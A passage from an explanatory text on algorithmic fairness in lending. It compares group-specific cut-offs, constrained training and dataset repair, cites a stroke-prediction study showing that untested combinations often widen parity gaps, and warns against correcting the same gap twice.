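### Choosing and combining methods

For a single model, group-specific cut-offs are the best starting point if the lender knows each applicant's group, may lawfully use it and has reliable test data. They take little work to apply or change, and the largest comparison supports them. Constrained training is worth trying when the law or missing data prevents the lender from using the group at decision time, though the lender should check whether the model has learned to use proxies for it.

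Repairing the dataset makes more sense than correcting each model when the publisher can't share the original records or doesn't know who will train the models. It also suits a publisher who wants to remove one influence, such as postcode, while keeping legitimate ones. But if the publisher is also the lender, repairing the data is a poor substitute for controlling the final decisions.

Repairing the data can also correct unfair rankings within a group, which changing the cut-offs can't. In the earlier example, the bank had refused 60 creditworthy members of B in one district, so a model trained on its records would rank everyone from that district at the bottom. Lowering B's cut-off would help other members of B first. A repair that removes postcode's influence would give people in the district the same scores as others with equal savings. The lender could then use group-specific cut-offs,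 where lawful, to close any remaining gap between A and B.

However, combining methods without testing them is risky. Souligne and colleagues tried many combinations in a model that predicts strokes among people with an irregular heartbeat. They trained it on 8,777 patients from six American states and tested it on 2,383 from five others, where a larger share of patients were Black and strokes were more common. Only 26% of the combinations reduced the parity gap, and on average the gap grew by 16 points.

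Some combinations of methods worked. A random forest with reweighing and group-balanced training samples reduced the largest parity gap between groups defined by both race and sex from 3.2 points to 1.2, while AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.813. Adding a reject option reduced the gap to 0.6 points with almost no further loss in AUC. These were among the best results from many attempts, so a developer would need to confirm them on new patients.

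Correcting the same gap twice can easily overshoot. Suppose a lender sets cut-offs of 65% for A and 35% for B. If its model was trained on the bank's original records, those cut-offs leave a 20-point gap in A's favour. If the model was trained on the overall-parity repair, the same cut-offs refuse everyone in A and approve B's high savers, leaving a 40-point gap in B's favour. Anyone who combines the methods should therefore train the model on the repaired data before using real applicants' records to choose the cut-offs.
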